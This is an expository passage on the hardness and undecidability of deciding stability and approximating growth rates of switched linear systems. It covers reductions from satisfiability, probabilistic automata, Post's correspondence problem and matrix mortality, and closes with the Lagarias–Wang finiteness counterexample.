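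The reduction requires approximating ρ with an error of roughly one over the dimension. Adding rows and columns of zeros to both matrices increases the dimension without changing ρ. With polynomially many added, the required error becomes one over the square root of the new dimension, or even one over its hundredth root. So it is NP-hard to approximate ρ with an error of one over any fixed positive power of the dimension, however small the power. The argument doesn't cover an error that stays constant as the dimension grows.

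### From growth rates to stability

Deciding only whether a switched system is stable is no easier in the worst case than computing ρ accurately. Dividing every mode by a number r divides ρ by r, so a fast test for stability would also be a fast test for whether ρ < r. We could then find ρ to any number of digits in polynomial time by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Tsitsiklis and Blondel conclude that it is NP-hard to decide whether every product formed from two given matrices is stable, meaning that its spectral radius is below 1.

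For the matrices of the reduction, a single stability test decides whether the formula is satisfiable. In the example with 50 variables and 200 clauses, r = 1.1072 lies between the two possible ranges of ρ. Replacing every 1 in the two matrices with 1/1.1072 = 625/692 gives a switched system that is strictly stable if the formula is unsatisfiable and has an exponentially diverging trajectory if it is satisfiable. Since ρ is never exactly 1 in these instances, the questions "ρ < 1?", "ρ ≤ 1?" and "are all products bounded?" have the same answer, so all three are NP-hard. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, derive the hardness of the first two from the 1997 theorem and then show that the last two are undecidable.

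The original paper also said, mistakenly, that deciding stability remains NP-hard for matrices with entries 0 and 1. *Lyapunov Exponents of Pairs of Matrices, a Correction* (Tsitsiklis and Blondel, 1997) replaced this condition with the weaker one that all nonzero entries are equal, as in the example above, and cited a polynomial-time algorithm by Leonid Gurvits for the 0/1 case. That case is easy because the arrows of both modes can be drawn in one network. If the network contains a cycle, the product that follows it returns at least one token to where it started, so its spectral radius is at least 1 and the system is not strictly stable. If there is no cycle, every token disappears after finitely many steps, so the system is stable. Deciding stability therefore only requires looking for a cycle, which is quick. The theorem on approximation still holds for 0/1 matrices, because telling 1.10716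 from 1.10726 is a different task from deciding whether ρ is below 1.

Approximating the growth rate of a bilinear system is also NP-hard. Such a system starts from one vector and repeatedly combines pairs of existing vectors, using a fixed rule that is linear in each of the two. *It is undecidable whether the growth rate of a given bilinear system is 1* (Rosenfeld, 2022) shows how to turn any finite set of modes, in polynomial time, into bilinear systems whose growth rates determine ρ. The approximation problem is therefore NP-hard even with coefficients 0 and 1. Interest in these growth rates came from the problem of bounding the number of minimal dominating sets in a tree.

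All these results assume that P and NP differ, which is still unproved as of December 2026. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post from June, considers whether an AI-generated proof might be near. A proof that P and NP differ would make the theorem unconditional without changing the reduction.

### What stays possible at a fixed accuracy

In 2000, Blondel and Tsitsiklis left open whether, for each fixed tolerance, an algorithm can approximate ρ in polynomial time. Blondel and Nesterov showed that this is possible if the number of modes is also fixed. Their method is simplest for nonnegative matrices.

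Take p such modes, each of dimension d, and let S be their sum. Expanding Sᵗ gives the sum of all products of length t. Since nothing in it is negative, no entry of any single product can exceed the corresponding entry of Sᵗ. The products therefore cannot grow faster than the powers of S, so ρ ≤ ρ(S). On the other hand S/p is the average of the modes, and adding an average to the set leaves ρ unchanged, so ρ(S)/p ≤ ρ. One ordinary spectral radius thus determines ρ up to a factor of p:

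ρ(S)/p ≤ ρ ≤ ρ(S).

Negative entries would ruin the upper bound. The modes A and −A, for instance, have sum zero.

A factor of 2 is a poor estimate of a growth rate, but there is a way to shrink it. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry a of A by the block aB. The k-th Kronecker power A^⊗k is the product of k copies of A, and it has dimension dᵏ. Two facts about it matter here. The Kronecker power of a product of modes is the product of their Kronecker powers, and the Euclidean norm of A^⊗k is ‖A‖ᵏ. Replacing every mode by its k-th Kronecker power therefore raises the norm of every product to the k-th power, and so replaces ρ by ρᵏ. If we apply the bound above to the new modes and take k-th roots, the factor p becomes p^(1/k):

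Sₖ = A₁^⊗k + … + Aₚ^⊗k,

ρ(Sₖ)^(1/k) / p^(1/k) ≤ ρ ≤ ρ(Sₖ)^(1/k).

The upper bound from this method, called Kronecker lifting, converges to ρ as k grows, even though the method never multiplies the matrices of two different modes together. Blondel and Nesterov found this somewhat surprising.

For the running pair at s = 1 the sum Sₖ has nonzero entries only in its first row and first column. Each has a 2 in the corner and ones everywhere else. Its spectral radius is 1 + 2^(k/2), and we can compare the bounds with the true value √2, about 1.414:

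| k | Rows of Sₖ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Guaranteed factor 2^(1/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.207 | 2.414 | 2.000 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.225 | 1.732 | 1.414 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.257 | 1.495 | 1.189 |
| 8 | 256 | 1.307 | 1.425 | 1.091 |

At k = 8 the upper bound is less than 1 per cent too high, well within the guarantee of about 9 per cent. Multiplying it by s = 0.7 gives 0.997, which is just below 1, so the pair is stable. The proof with the Euclidean norm took only one line, but for most pairs nobody knows such a convenient norm in advance. In an earlier version of the work, *Fast and precise approximations of the joint spectral radius* (2003), Blondel and Nesterov mention a variant that takes the larger of the two corresponding entries instead of their sum. The guarantee is the same, but for the running pair the upper bound at k = 8 falls to 1.419.

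For two modes, the upper bound is guaranteed to exceed ρ by at most 10 per cent once k is 8, and by at most 1 per cent once k is 70. In general, k = (ln p)/ε, rounded up, guarantees an accuracy of 1 − ε, and the matrix then has about d^((ln p)/ε) rows. For fixed p and ε, this is a fixed power of d, so the running time is polynomial. For matrices with negative entries, Blondel and Nesterov first apply a semidefinite lifting, which restores the sign property on which the argument depends, and get a running time of the same form.

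Although d⁷⁰ is polynomial in d, it is impractically large even for small matrices. For two 10 × 10 matrices, the method needs 10⁸ rows to get within 10 per cent and 10⁷⁰ to get within 1 per cent. Many of these rows are repeats, because the lifted state consists of all products of k coordinates of x and lists x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ separately. If we keep one copy of each product, the bounds and the guarantee still hold, and the number of rows falls from dᵏ to the number of ways to choose k items from d + k − 1. For the 10 × 10 matrices, that is 24,310 rows for 10 per cent, which a computer can handle, and about 2 × 10¹¹ for 1 per cent, which is still too many for a general routine. In two dimensions, 71 rows are enough for 1 per cent. For any fixed d, the number of rows grows only like k^(d−1), so the running time is polynomial in 1/ε. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because the reduction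 needs matrices whose dimension grows with the size of the formula.

Kronecker lifting also settles a question from the original paper. Tsitsiklis and Blondel reported a reviewer's suggestion that the theorem might be strengthened to a constant error, so that for some small fixed ε no polynomial-time algorithm would achieve that accuracy unless P = NP. The proof would start from the fact that the largest number of clauses that can be true together is hard even to approximate. This cannot work for pairs of matrices, because Kronecker lifting achieves every fixed accuracy for them in polynomial time. Since ρ = M^(1/(n+2)), any constant-factor gap in the number of true clauses shrinks in ρ as n grows. Suppose that in every unsatisfiable formula at least an eighth of the clauses were false under any assignment. With 50 variables, ρ would then differ between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas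 by a factor of (8/7)^(1/52), or 0.26 per cent, and with more variables by even less.

The suggestion remains possible if the number of modes may grow with the dimension, because the exponent (ln p)/ε then grows too, though only logarithmically in p. If achieving a constant error were NP-hard in that setting, every problem in NP would have an algorithm whose running time is n raised to a power of log n, where n is now the size of the instance. Most complexity theorists consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP.

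Lifting doesn't help with the formula of 50 variables and 200 clauses. Separating 1.10716 from 1.10726 would need k of about 7,200, and Sₖ would have more than 10^28,000 rows. Trying all 2⁵⁰ assignments, about 10¹⁵, would be far quicker. Blondel and Nesterov prove that, given two matrices without negative entries and a whole number k, it is NP-hard to decide whether the spectral radius of A₁^⊗k + A₂^⊗k is below 1. This would be easy if the sum were given as a single matrix written out in full, but the input is only the two small matrices and k, and writing out their lifted sum can take exponentially long.

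## Why boundedness under switching is undecidable

An NP-hard problem can still have an algorithm that is slow but always right. Two of the stability questions have no algorithm, however slow, that is always right. In 2000 Blondel and Tsitsiklis proved that, given two rational matrices, it is undecidable whether ρ ≤ 1, and also whether all products of the two stay below one common bound. The theorem does not cover whether ρ < 1, and it does not extend to integer matrices, for which boundedness is decidable.

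The proof is a reduction from a problem about machines that move at random.

### Automata and the emptiness problem

A probabilistic finite automaton, a kind of machine that Michael Rabin first studied in 1963, has finitely many states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter a has a matrix Pₐ. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine moves from state i to state j when it reads a. Such a matrix is stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and every row sums to 1. A row vector q gives the probability of starting in each state, and a column vector η has a 1 for every accepting state and a 0 for every other. The probability that the machine is in an accepting state after reading w = a₁a₂…aₜ is

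f(w) = q Pₐ₁ Pₐ₂ ⋯ Pₐₜ η.

The emptiness problem asks whether any word at all has f(w) > λ, for a given automaton and a given threshold λ between 0 and 1. (Earlier λ stood for the Lyapunov exponent. From here on it is the threshold.)

This already resembles a switched system, with letters as modes and words as switching signals. The distribution is a row vector and the state of a switched system is a column vector, but transposing all the matrices converts one into the other without affecting ρ or boundedness. However, the products here cannot grow. A stochastic matrix only redistributes probability, so every product of such matrices has norm exactly 1 in the norm that takes the largest absolute row sum.

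### From acceptance to growth

Blondel and Tsitsiklis keep the stochastic matrices and add one more, the restart matrix

P* = (1/λ) η q.

Its row for each accepting state is q/λ, and its other rows are zero. It helps to think of an amount of liquid instead of a probability. Pour one litre into the start states and read the word w. Then f(w) litres are in accepting states. The restart matrix throws the rest away, multiplies what was accepted by 1/λ and pours it back in at the start. In symbols, writing P_w for the product that belongs to w,

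q P_w P* = (f(w)/λ) q.

So f(w)/λ is an eigenvalue of P_w P*. If f(w) > λ for some word w, this eigenvalue is above 1, and repeating the word and the restart makes the products grow exponentially, so they are unbounded and ρ > 1.

Now suppose that no word passes the threshold. Two restarts with a word between them satisfy

P* P_w P* = (f(w)/λ) P*,

and no entry on the right is larger than the corresponding entry of P*. In any long product we can therefore replace everything from the first restart to the last by a single P* without making any entry smaller. What remains is P_u P* P_v, where u is the word before the first restart and v the word after the last. The row sums of P* are at most 1/λ, and multiplying by stochastic matrices on either side cannot raise the largest one. Every product thus has norm at most 1/λ, so the products are bounded and ρ ≤ 1. In fact ρ is exactly 1, because a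 stochastic matrix has eigenvalue 1.

An algorithm for either stability question would therefore decide emptiness. These sets never have ρ below 1, so the proof does not cover strict stability.

The same two formulas give the exact value of ρ. A repeating pattern consists of rounds, each a word followed by a restart. A round with the word w takes |w| + 1 steps, where |w| is the number of letters in w, and multiplies the volume by f(w)/λ. Mixing different rounds never gives faster growth per step than repeating the best one. By the Berger–Wang theorem, ρ is therefore the larger of 1 and the supremum of (f(w)/λ)^(1/(|w|+1)) over all words w.

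Two small cases show both outcomes. Take an automaton with two states and a single letter, which starts in state 1 and accepts in state 2, and set λ = 3/4. Then

P* = (0 0; 4/3 0),

and together with the letter's matrix P this is already a pair of modes. Applied twice in a row, P* gives zero, and P alone never makes anything grow.

Let P = (1/2 1/2; 0 1). At each step the machine leaves state 1 with probability 1/2, and it never comes back, so after t steps it accepts with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵗ. Two steps reach 3/4 but don't exceed it. Three steps give 7/8, and

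P³P* = (7/6 0; 4/3 0).

This product of four matrices has spectral radius 7/6, so ρ is at least (7/6)^(1/4), about 1.039. Waiting one step longer makes the acceptance probability 15/16, so the round multiplies the volume by 5/4 in five steps, a slightly higher rate per step. No other round length gives a higher rate, so ρ = (5/4)^(1/5), about 1.046.

If all four entries of P are 1/2, the machine's next state doesn't depend on its current one, and it accepts with probability 1/2 however long it runs. Each round therefore reduces the volume by a third. No product has norm above 4/3, and ρ equals 1.

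### Down to two matrices

An automaton with several letters gives more than two modes, A₁ to Aₘ, each of dimension n. Blondel and Tsitsiklis reduce these to two by stacking m copies of the state in one vector of length nm. One new mode, A, applies A₁ to the first block, A₂ to the second and so on. The other, T, shifts the blocks cyclically by one place.

Shifting a block to position i, applying A, and shifting the block back applies Aᵢ to it. Every product of the old modes therefore appears as a block in some product of A and T. These steps also apply other modes to the other blocks, but every nonzero block in a product of A and T is still a product of old modes or the identity. So the new pair is bounded exactly when the old set is, and likewise for ρ ≤ 1. One old step can take m + 1 new ones, so if ρ was above 1 for the old set, it can be much closer to 1 for the new pair.

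Blondel and Tsitsiklis also carry the boundedness result over to systems in which the sign of one coordinate selects the mode.

### Why no algorithm can decide emptiness

All of this depends on the undecidability of the emptiness problem. In 2000, Blondel and Tsitsiklis warned that nobody had published a complete proof of that result. They relied on a few lines in a 1971 book by Azaria Paz, which refer to a long series of lemmas elsewhere in the book. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) fills this gap by presenting three self-contained proofs from the literature. It traces the result to a 1969 paper by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, which almost all later writers had overlooked in favour of Paz.

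Nasu and Honda started from Post's correspondence problem. An instance is a list of pairs of words, (v₁, w₁), (v₂, w₂) and so on, and the question is whether some sequence of indices, with repetitions allowed, makes the joined v-words equal to the joined w-words. For the pairs (1, 101) and (011, 1), the sequence 1, 2 works, since both sides are then 1011. No algorithm can answer this question for every instance. For any program, one can write down pairs that match only if the joined words spell out the program's whole run, from start to halt. Deciding whether a match exists would therefore decide the halting problem.

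An automaton can look for a match by storing binary fractions, and two states are enough to store one. The automaton has states 0 and 1 and starts in state 0, and the fraction is the probability that it is in state 1. For each digit it reads, it tosses a fair coin. On heads it stays where it is, and on tails it moves to the state named by the digit. This changes the fraction from x to x/2 if the digit is 0 and to x/2 + 1/2 if the digit is 1, which inserts the digit directly after the binary point. The matrix for the digit 1 is P from the first worked case, and the 7/8 found there is 0.111 in binary.

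Combining each word's digits into one matrix gives an automaton whose letters are the indices of the pairs. After it reads a sequence of indices, its acceptance probability φ is the fraction whose digits are the corresponding v-words joined in reverse order. A second automaton does the same for the w-words, with acceptance probability ψ. The reversal doesn't matter because the question is only whether some sequence exists. Final zeros would not change the fraction, so a harmless recoding ensures that no word ends in 0.

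It remains to test whether φ = ψ by looking only at a single acceptance probability. The identity

½ φψ + ¼ (1 − φ²) + ¼ (1 − ψ²) = ½ − ¼ (φ − ψ)²

does it. Each term on the left is something that an automaton can carry out. With probability ½ it runs one copy of each automaton and accepts if both accept. With probability ¼ it runs two independent copies of the v-automaton and accepts unless both do, and with the remaining ¼ it does the same with the w-automaton. The total reaches ½ exactly when the words match, and otherwise stays below it.

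A matching sequence must exceed the threshold, not just reach it, so we halve all the probabilities, set the threshold at ¼, and add a bonus of γᴸ/8 for a sequence of L indices. Rote chooses γ so small that the bonus can at most make up the shortfall of a sequence that doesn't match, so only a matching sequence can exceed ¼. For the two pairs above, γ is 1/64. The index 1 alone gives the fractions ½ and ⅝, and the machine accepts with probability ¼ − 1/512 + 1/512, which is exactly ¼. The matching sequence gives ¼ + 1/32,768. After adding the restart matrix, we get ρ = (1 + 1/8192)^(1/3), about 1.00004.

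Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found a different proof in 1989, using ideas of Rūsiņš Freivalds. It simulates a machine with two counters that can carry out any computation, even though it can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 or test for zero. The automaton reads a record of such a computation, in which the length of a block of repeated symbols gives the value of a counter. Finite memory is enough to check everything in the record except whether two blocks have the right relative lengths, because blocks can be arbitrarily long.

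The automaton lacks the memory to compare the lengths i and j of two blocks directly, so it uses coin tosses. It tosses a red coin twice for each symbol of the first block, an orange coin twice for each symbol of the second, and a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in either block. It only has to store which coins have shown tails. The probability of no tails is 4⁻ⁱ for red, 4⁻ʲ for orange, and 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺ʲ⁾ each for blue and green. The red and orange probabilities have a larger sum than the blue and green ones unless i = j, when the sums are equal. The automaton also tracks i − j modulo 12, which directly detects any difference smaller than 12. If the lengths differ, the verdict "different" is then at least 2,048 times as likely as "same".

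Usually every coin shows tails at some point and there is no verdict, so the input must repeat the record many times. The automaton waits for a copy on which all the comparisons agree. It accepts as soon as they all give "same", and rejects after ten copies on which they all give "different". If the counter machine halts, some word has an acceptance probability above 0.99, and if it doesn't, every word stays below 0.01. But the accepting words are very long. Rote estimates that a computation of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) copies, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for a machine that halts after ten steps.

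### How small the undecidable cases are

The original theorem put no limit on the dimension of the matrices. Blondel and Canterini (2003), in *Undecidable Problems for Probabilistic Automata of Fixed Dimension*, proved that emptiness is undecidable for probabilistic automata with two letters and 46 states. They state as a corollary that boundedness is undecidable for two nonnegative 47 × 47 matrices, but they don't write out the proof, saying only that it follows easily from an adapted reduction.

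The sizes have since shrunk, partly because Post's problem turned out to be undecidable with only five pairs of words. Rote uses this result to update older ones by Volker Claus and Mika Hirvensalo, and gets five automaton matrices of size 9 × 9, or two of size 20 × 20. The restart matrix adds one mode without changing the dimension. Massar (2026), in *Undecidability of consistency of generalized probabilistic theories*, therefore states that boundedness is undecidable for six 9 × 9 matrices, three 20 × 20 matrices, or two 54 × 54 matrices. Massar uses these results to show that it is undecidable whether any consistent physical theory can contain all the candidate laws of motion in a given finite list, because unbounded products would eventually produce a negative probability.

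More recently Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, reduced the automata to four 7 × 7 matrices, or two of size 18 × 18. Putting these through the same reduction gives the last two rows of this table:

| Automaton matrices | Modes after adding the restart | Pair after compression |
|---|---|---|
| five 9 × 9 | six 9 × 9 | 54 × 54 |
| two 20 × 20 | three 20 × 20 | 60 × 60 |
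| four 7 × 7 | five 7 × 7 | 35 × 35 |
| two 18 × 18 | three 18 × 18 | 54 × 54 |

A system with five modes and seven state variables is not large by engineering standards. The 2025 paper also has a version with six fixed 7 × 7 matrices, in which only the start distribution q varies. Since q appears only in the restart matrix and the automaton has a single accepting state, the resulting switched systems have seven modes each and differ from one another in only one row of one matrix. No algorithm can decide boundedness even within this family.

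According to Rote, emptiness remains undecidable even for two matrices with entries 0, ½ and 1, a single start state, a single accepting state and any fixed threshold. With λ = ½, the restart matrix then has a single nonzero entry, 2. Rote also notes that it is undecidable whether ρ exceeds 1 even for two strictly positive matrices, which settles a conjecture by Vuong Bui.

### Undecidable, but computable to any accuracy

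We can compute ρ as accurately as we like, but we cannot always find out whether it is at most 1. In the second worked case, the largest norm N(t) is 4/3 for every length t, so the upper bound on ρ is (4/3)^(1/t), while the lower bound stays at 1. After 100 steps we know that ρ is between 1 and 1.0029, and after 1,000 steps between 1 and 1.0003. However small the interval gets, it contains 1 as well as numbers above 1, so we need a separate argument about this automaton to show that ρ = 1.

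In the first worked case, the same computation succeeds because it finds a product of length 4 with spectral radius 7/6. In general, whenever ρ > 1, some finite product has spectral radius greater than 1, and an exhaustive search will eventually find it. So "ρ > 1" is semi-decidable. If "ρ ≤ 1" were semi-decidable too, we could decide whether ρ ≤ 1, which is impossible in general. Boundedness isn't semi-decidable either, because it is equivalent to ρ ≤ 1 for the sets built from automata.

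If every bounded system had a finite certificate of boundedness that a computer could check, a program could try every possible certificate until it found a valid one, and boundedness would be semi-decidable. It isn't, so whatever kind of certificate we choose, some bounded systems don't have one. As we saw earlier, every bounded system does have a norm that no mode increases, but for some systems no such norm can be written down in a form that a general-purpose checker can verify.

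Blondel and Tsitsiklis also show that no algorithm can compute from the matrices a length t at which the best product is certain to attain ρ exactly. If one could, checking all products of that length would settle whether ρ ≤ 1. The translation from programs shows why we can't know in advance how long to search. If a program runs for a trillion steps before it halts, the corresponding switched system is unstable, but the shortest product that grows must encode the entire run.

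The longer this product is, the closer ρ is to 1. In the construction from Post's problem, if the shortest match has L indices, then ρ = (1 + γᴸ/2)^(1/(L+1)). With γ = 1/64 and L = 100, ρ exceeds 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Condon and Lipton's automata have a wide gap in acceptance probability, but ρ measures growth per step, and growth by a factor of about 2 over an extremely long word again leaves ρ barely above 1. This is unavoidable, because if we could compute from the matrices some δ > 0 such that ρ is never strictly between 1 and 1 + δ, approximating ρ with an error below δ/2 would decide whether ρ ≤ 1.

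An engineer who only needs to distinguish ρ ≤ 1 from ρ ≥ 1.001 can therefore always get an answer, although the computation may take a very long time.

### Growth rates that no algorithm can approximate

For the other two growth rates even this much is impossible. These are the subradius ρ_min, which is the rate under the most favourable switching, and the random rate, which is e raised to the Lyapunov exponent. In their 1997 paper Tsitsiklis and Blondel consider algorithms that may make an absolute error K and a relative error L at the same time, so that their output p* only has to satisfy

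|p* − p| ≤ K + Lp,

where p is the true value. They prove that for any K > 0 and any L < 1 no such algorithm exists for ρ_min, for the random rate, or for any quantity that always lies between the two. We can set K to a million and L to 0.99, and the task is still impossible.

The proof uses matrix mortality, the problem of deciding whether some product of given integer matrices is the zero matrix. Michael Paterson proved this problem undecidable for 3 × 3 matrices in 1970. The proof replaces each such matrix A with a larger matrix with blocks cA and d, where c and d are positive constants.

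- If some product of the original matrices is zero, a favourable switching signal can use it to wipe out the large block. Random switching will also hit upon it sooner or later, with probability 1. Only the number d remains, and both rates are equal to d.
- If no product is zero, every product of t original matrices has an entry of absolute value at least 1, because the entries are integers. After scaling, this entry is at least cᵗ, so both rates are at least c.

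We can make the gap wider than any permitted error by choosing c much larger than d. For K = 1 and L = ½, we can take d = 1 and c = 8. The output is then at most 2.5 if a zero product exists and at least 3 if none does, so the algorithm would decide mortality.

The argument does not work for ρ, because an adversary seeking growth can avoid the zero product. Upper and lower bounds on ρ also converge to the same value. For ρ_min, the norm of any product gives an upper bound, but by the theorem no computable lower bounds converge to ρ_min for every set of matrices.

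Tsitsiklis and Blondel state the result for a pair of 49 × 49 integer matrices, one of them diagonal. Their formula for the dimension is 6k + 7, where k is the number of word pairs in Post's problem. That problem is now known to be undecidable with five pairs, which lowers the dimension to 37. They also show that it is undecidable whether two given matrices have a stable product, a question that matters to designers who can choose the switching signal. They leave open whether the theorem still holds for irreducible sets of matrices. For pairs of matrices with entries 0 and 1, they show only that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the growth rates of the products unless P = NP.

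The correction by Tsitsiklis and Blondel discussed earlier has "Lyapunov Exponents" in its title, but it does not affect this theorem.

Two-dimensional mortality remained open for much longer, until *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (November 2026) proved it undecidable for families of exactly 5,799 matrices. The extra block d in the construction above only keeps the rates positive, so we can leave it out for ρ_min. After we multiply every matrix by c, the subradius is zero if the family is mortal and at least c if it isn't. So no algorithm can approximate the subradius even for 2 × 2 matrices, if there are enough of them.

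The subradius is also less robust than ρ, which varies continuously with the matrices. *Continuity properties of the lower spectral radius* (2013) points out that the subradius is in general only upper semicontinuous, so a tiny change in the matrices can make it drop suddenly but cannot make it jump up. Consider two modes in the plane, one that projects every state onto the horizontal axis and one that rotates it by an angle θ. For every θ, ρ = 1. At θ = 0 the rotation does nothing, so every product has norm 1 and ρ_min = 1. At θ = 1° we can project, rotate 90 times and project again, which sends every state to zero, so ρ_min = 0. The same happens at θ = 0.01° with 9,000 rotations.

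Matrices with only positive entries avoid these difficulties, since no product of them can be zero. *On asymptotic properties of matrix semigroups with an invariant cone* (2012) proves that the subradius is continuous near any set of such matrices. *Effective estimates on the top Lyapunov exponents for random matrix products* (Jurga and Morris, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm for the random rate of positive 2 × 2 matrices that uses only the eigenvalues of finite products.

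## Whether strict stability is decidable, and the finiteness property

The proof that "ρ ≤ 1" is undecidable uses only sets that are not strictly stable, so it does not settle whether an algorithm can decide "ρ < 1" for rational matrices. That question still seems to be open.

Two exhaustive searches give a partial answer. The first computes N(t), the largest norm among products of length t, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops when N(t) is below 1. This happens for some t exactly when ρ < 1, because N(t)^(1/t) is never less than ρ and converges to it. For the running pair at s = 0.7, in the norm that takes the largest absolute coordinate, the search stops at t = 2, where N(2) = 0.98. The second search, described earlier, looks for a product with spectral radius above 1 and succeeds exactly when ρ > 1. If ρ = 1, neither search stops.

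| Question | Can a search confirm "yes"? | Can a search confirm "no"? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is ρ < 1? | yes, by finding a length at which all norms are below 1 | unknown | unknown |
| Is ρ ≤ 1? | no | yes, by finding a product with spectral radius above 1 | no |
| Is ρ = 1? | no | yes, by running both searches side by side | no |
| Is ρ > 1? | yes, by finding a product with spectral radius above 1 | no | no |

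The answers for "ρ = 1" follow from the sets built from automata, because each of those sets satisfies ρ = 1 exactly when it satisfies ρ ≤ 1.

### What a margin changes

The difficulty lies only at the boundary, ρ = 1. If we know that ρ differs from 1 by at least δ, we can approximate ρ with an error below δ and check whether the result is less than 1.

We can even compute in advance how long the products have to be. Colbrook and Stepaniants (2026), in *Numerical Linear Algebra, Explained*, prove that for modes of dimension d ≥ 2 with Euclidean norm at most L and ρ > 0,

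N(t) ≤ Θ · (Lt)^(d−1) · ρ^(t−d+1), where Θ = d · (2ed²/(d−1))^(d−1)

and e is about 2.718. (If ρ = 0, every product of length d or more is zero.) ChatGPT generated the proof, and there is a formal version for the proof checker Lean. If ρ is at most 1 − δ, the right-hand side tends to zero at a known speed, so we can calculate a length T at which it is below 1. For modes in the plane with norm at most 2 and δ = 0.01, T is 1,147.

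Checking a single length T is then enough. If N(T) is below 1, the system is strictly stable. Otherwise, ρ is greater than 1 − δ. Without any promise about ρ, the procedure always halts and reports either that the system is strictly stable or that its stability margin is less than δ. Both can be true of the same system, but the procedure reports only one. If ρ is promised never to lie strictly between 1 − δ and 1, the second report implies that the system is not strictly stable.

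Two modes have about 10³⁴⁵ products of length 1,147, which is too many to enumerate. But for two 2×2 matrices with no negative entries, the Kronecker lifting described earlier can make the same distinction with a matrix of 71 rows. For pairs of matrices, NP-hardness appears only when the margin may shrink as the problem grows, as it does in the instances built from logical formulas.

The margin also has to cover errors in the model. Colbrook and Stepaniants show that changing every mode by at most η in Euclidean norm changes ρ by at most

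d(2d + 1) · L^(1−1/d) · η^(1/d),

provided that L bounds the norms of both the old and the new modes. In the plane with L = 1 this is 10√η, so knowing the matrices to within a millionth guarantees ρ only to within 0.01. The root is unavoidable. The matrix (0 1; 0 0) has spectral radius 0, but (0 1; η 0) has √η, which is a thousandth when η is a millionth. In dimension d the corresponding example gives the d-th root of η.

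### If a repeated pattern were always the worst case

Even without a margin, we can improve the second search by stopping it when it finds a product with spectral radius at least 1, instead of above 1. Repeating such a product gives a trajectory that does not shrink to zero, so the system is not strictly stable. The two searches then fail only if ρ = 1 and every finite product has spectral radius below 1.

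A set of modes has the finiteness property if some product P of some length t satisfies ρ(P)^(1/t) = ρ, so repeating one finite pattern of modes forever attains the worst-case growth rate. For such a set with ρ = 1, P has spectral radius 1 and the search finds it. Strict stability is therefore decidable for sets with the finiteness property, as Jungers and Blondel conclude in *On the Finiteness Property for Rational Matrices*.

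Jeffrey Lagarias and Yang Wang conjectured in *The finiteness conjecture for the generalized spectral radius* (1995) that every finite set of real matrices has the finiteness property. If they had been right, strict stability would be decidable.

The question "ρ ≤ 1" would still have been undecidable. In fact, every set built from an automaton and a restart matrix has the finiteness property. If ρ = 1, any of the stochastic matrices attains it. If ρ > 1, each round, which consists of a word and a restart, multiplies the volume of liquid by at most 1/λ. The growth rate per step over a very long round is therefore at most slightly above 1, so only finitely many words could attain the maximum, and one of them does. The finiteness property doesn't make "ρ ≤ 1" decidable because a product with spectral radius exactly 1 proves ρ ≥ 1 but doesn't rule out a longer product with a larger rate.

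A stronger version, the effective finiteness conjecture, held that an algorithm could compute, from rational matrices, a length at which an optimal product is certain to appear. The result of Blondel and Tsitsiklis on product lengths, described earlier, refutes it. Strict stability could still be decidable, because the two searches don't need an optimal product. When ρ > 1, they can stop at the first product whose spectral radius is at least 1, even if a far longer one grows faster.

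### Two shears and an irrational proportion

The finiteness conjecture lasted seven years. Hare, Morris and colleagues (2010), in *An Explicit Counterexample to the Lagarias-Wang Finiteness Conjecture*, recount that Thierry Bousch and Jean Mairesse proved in 2002 that counterexamples exist among pairs of 2 × 2 matrices. In 2003 Vincent Blondel, Jacques Theys and Alexander Vladimirov gave a more elementary proof with two scaled shears. It is enough to scale one of them:

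U = (1 1; 0 1) and αV = α · (1 0; 1 1), with α between 0 and 1.

U adds the second coordinate to the first, and V adds the first to the second. Each use of V also multiplies the product by α, which reduces the growth an adversary can achieve when α < 1. At α = 1, alternating U and V is best, because UV has spectral radius 2.618 and each shear has Euclidean norm √2.618, so the lower and upper bounds on ρ both equal √2.618. At α = 0, the adversary uses only U. For α between 0 and 1, the adversary uses V less often than U and spaces the uses of V as evenly as possible.

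For each α there is exactly one best proportion of V. This proportion changes continuously from 0 to ½ as α goes from 0 to 1, so it is irrational for some α. A repeated pattern of length t with m copies of V has the proportion m/t, which is rational. So when the best proportion is irrational, no repeated pattern can match it, and none attains ρ.

The elementary proof replaces the continuity of the proportion with a counting argument. For each pattern, the values of α at which it is optimal form a closed set, because both ρ and the pattern's own growth rate vary continuously with α. Two patterns can be optimal at the same α only if they are shifts or repetitions of one another. There are only countably many patterns, and a closed interval cannot be a union of countably many disjoint closed sets if more than one of them is nonempty. Here at least two are nonempty, since U is optimal at α =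 0 and UV at α = 1. So some values of α have no optimal pattern. There are uncountably many such values, since otherwise we could add each one as its own closed set and get the same contradiction.

That argument doesn't produce a single such α. Hare and colleagues found one:

α* = ∏ (1 − τₙ₋₁/(τₙτₙ₊₁))^((−1)ⁿFₙ₊₁) over n = 1, 2, 3, … ≈ 0.7493265.

Here F₁, F₂, F₃, … are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, …. The integers τ₀, τ₁, τ₂, … begin 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 10, 37 and follow the rule τₙ₊₁ = τₙτₙ₋₁ − τₙ₋₂. From τ₁ on, they are the traces (sums of diagonal entries) of products of U and V along longer and longer Fibonacci patterns. The patterns start from U, and each later one comes from replacing every U in the previous pattern with UV and every V with U. In the limit this gives the infinite Fibonacci word UVUUVUVU…, in which the proportion of V is (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382, which is the best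 proportion at α*.

Repeating longer and longer pieces of the word brings the growth rate closer to ρ:

| Repeated pattern | Proportion of V | Growth factor per step at α* |
|---|---|---|
| UV | 1/2 | 1.400629 |
| UVU | 1/3 | 1.408876 |
| UVUUV | 2/5 | 1.409245 |
| UVUUVUVU | 3/8 | 1.409247 |

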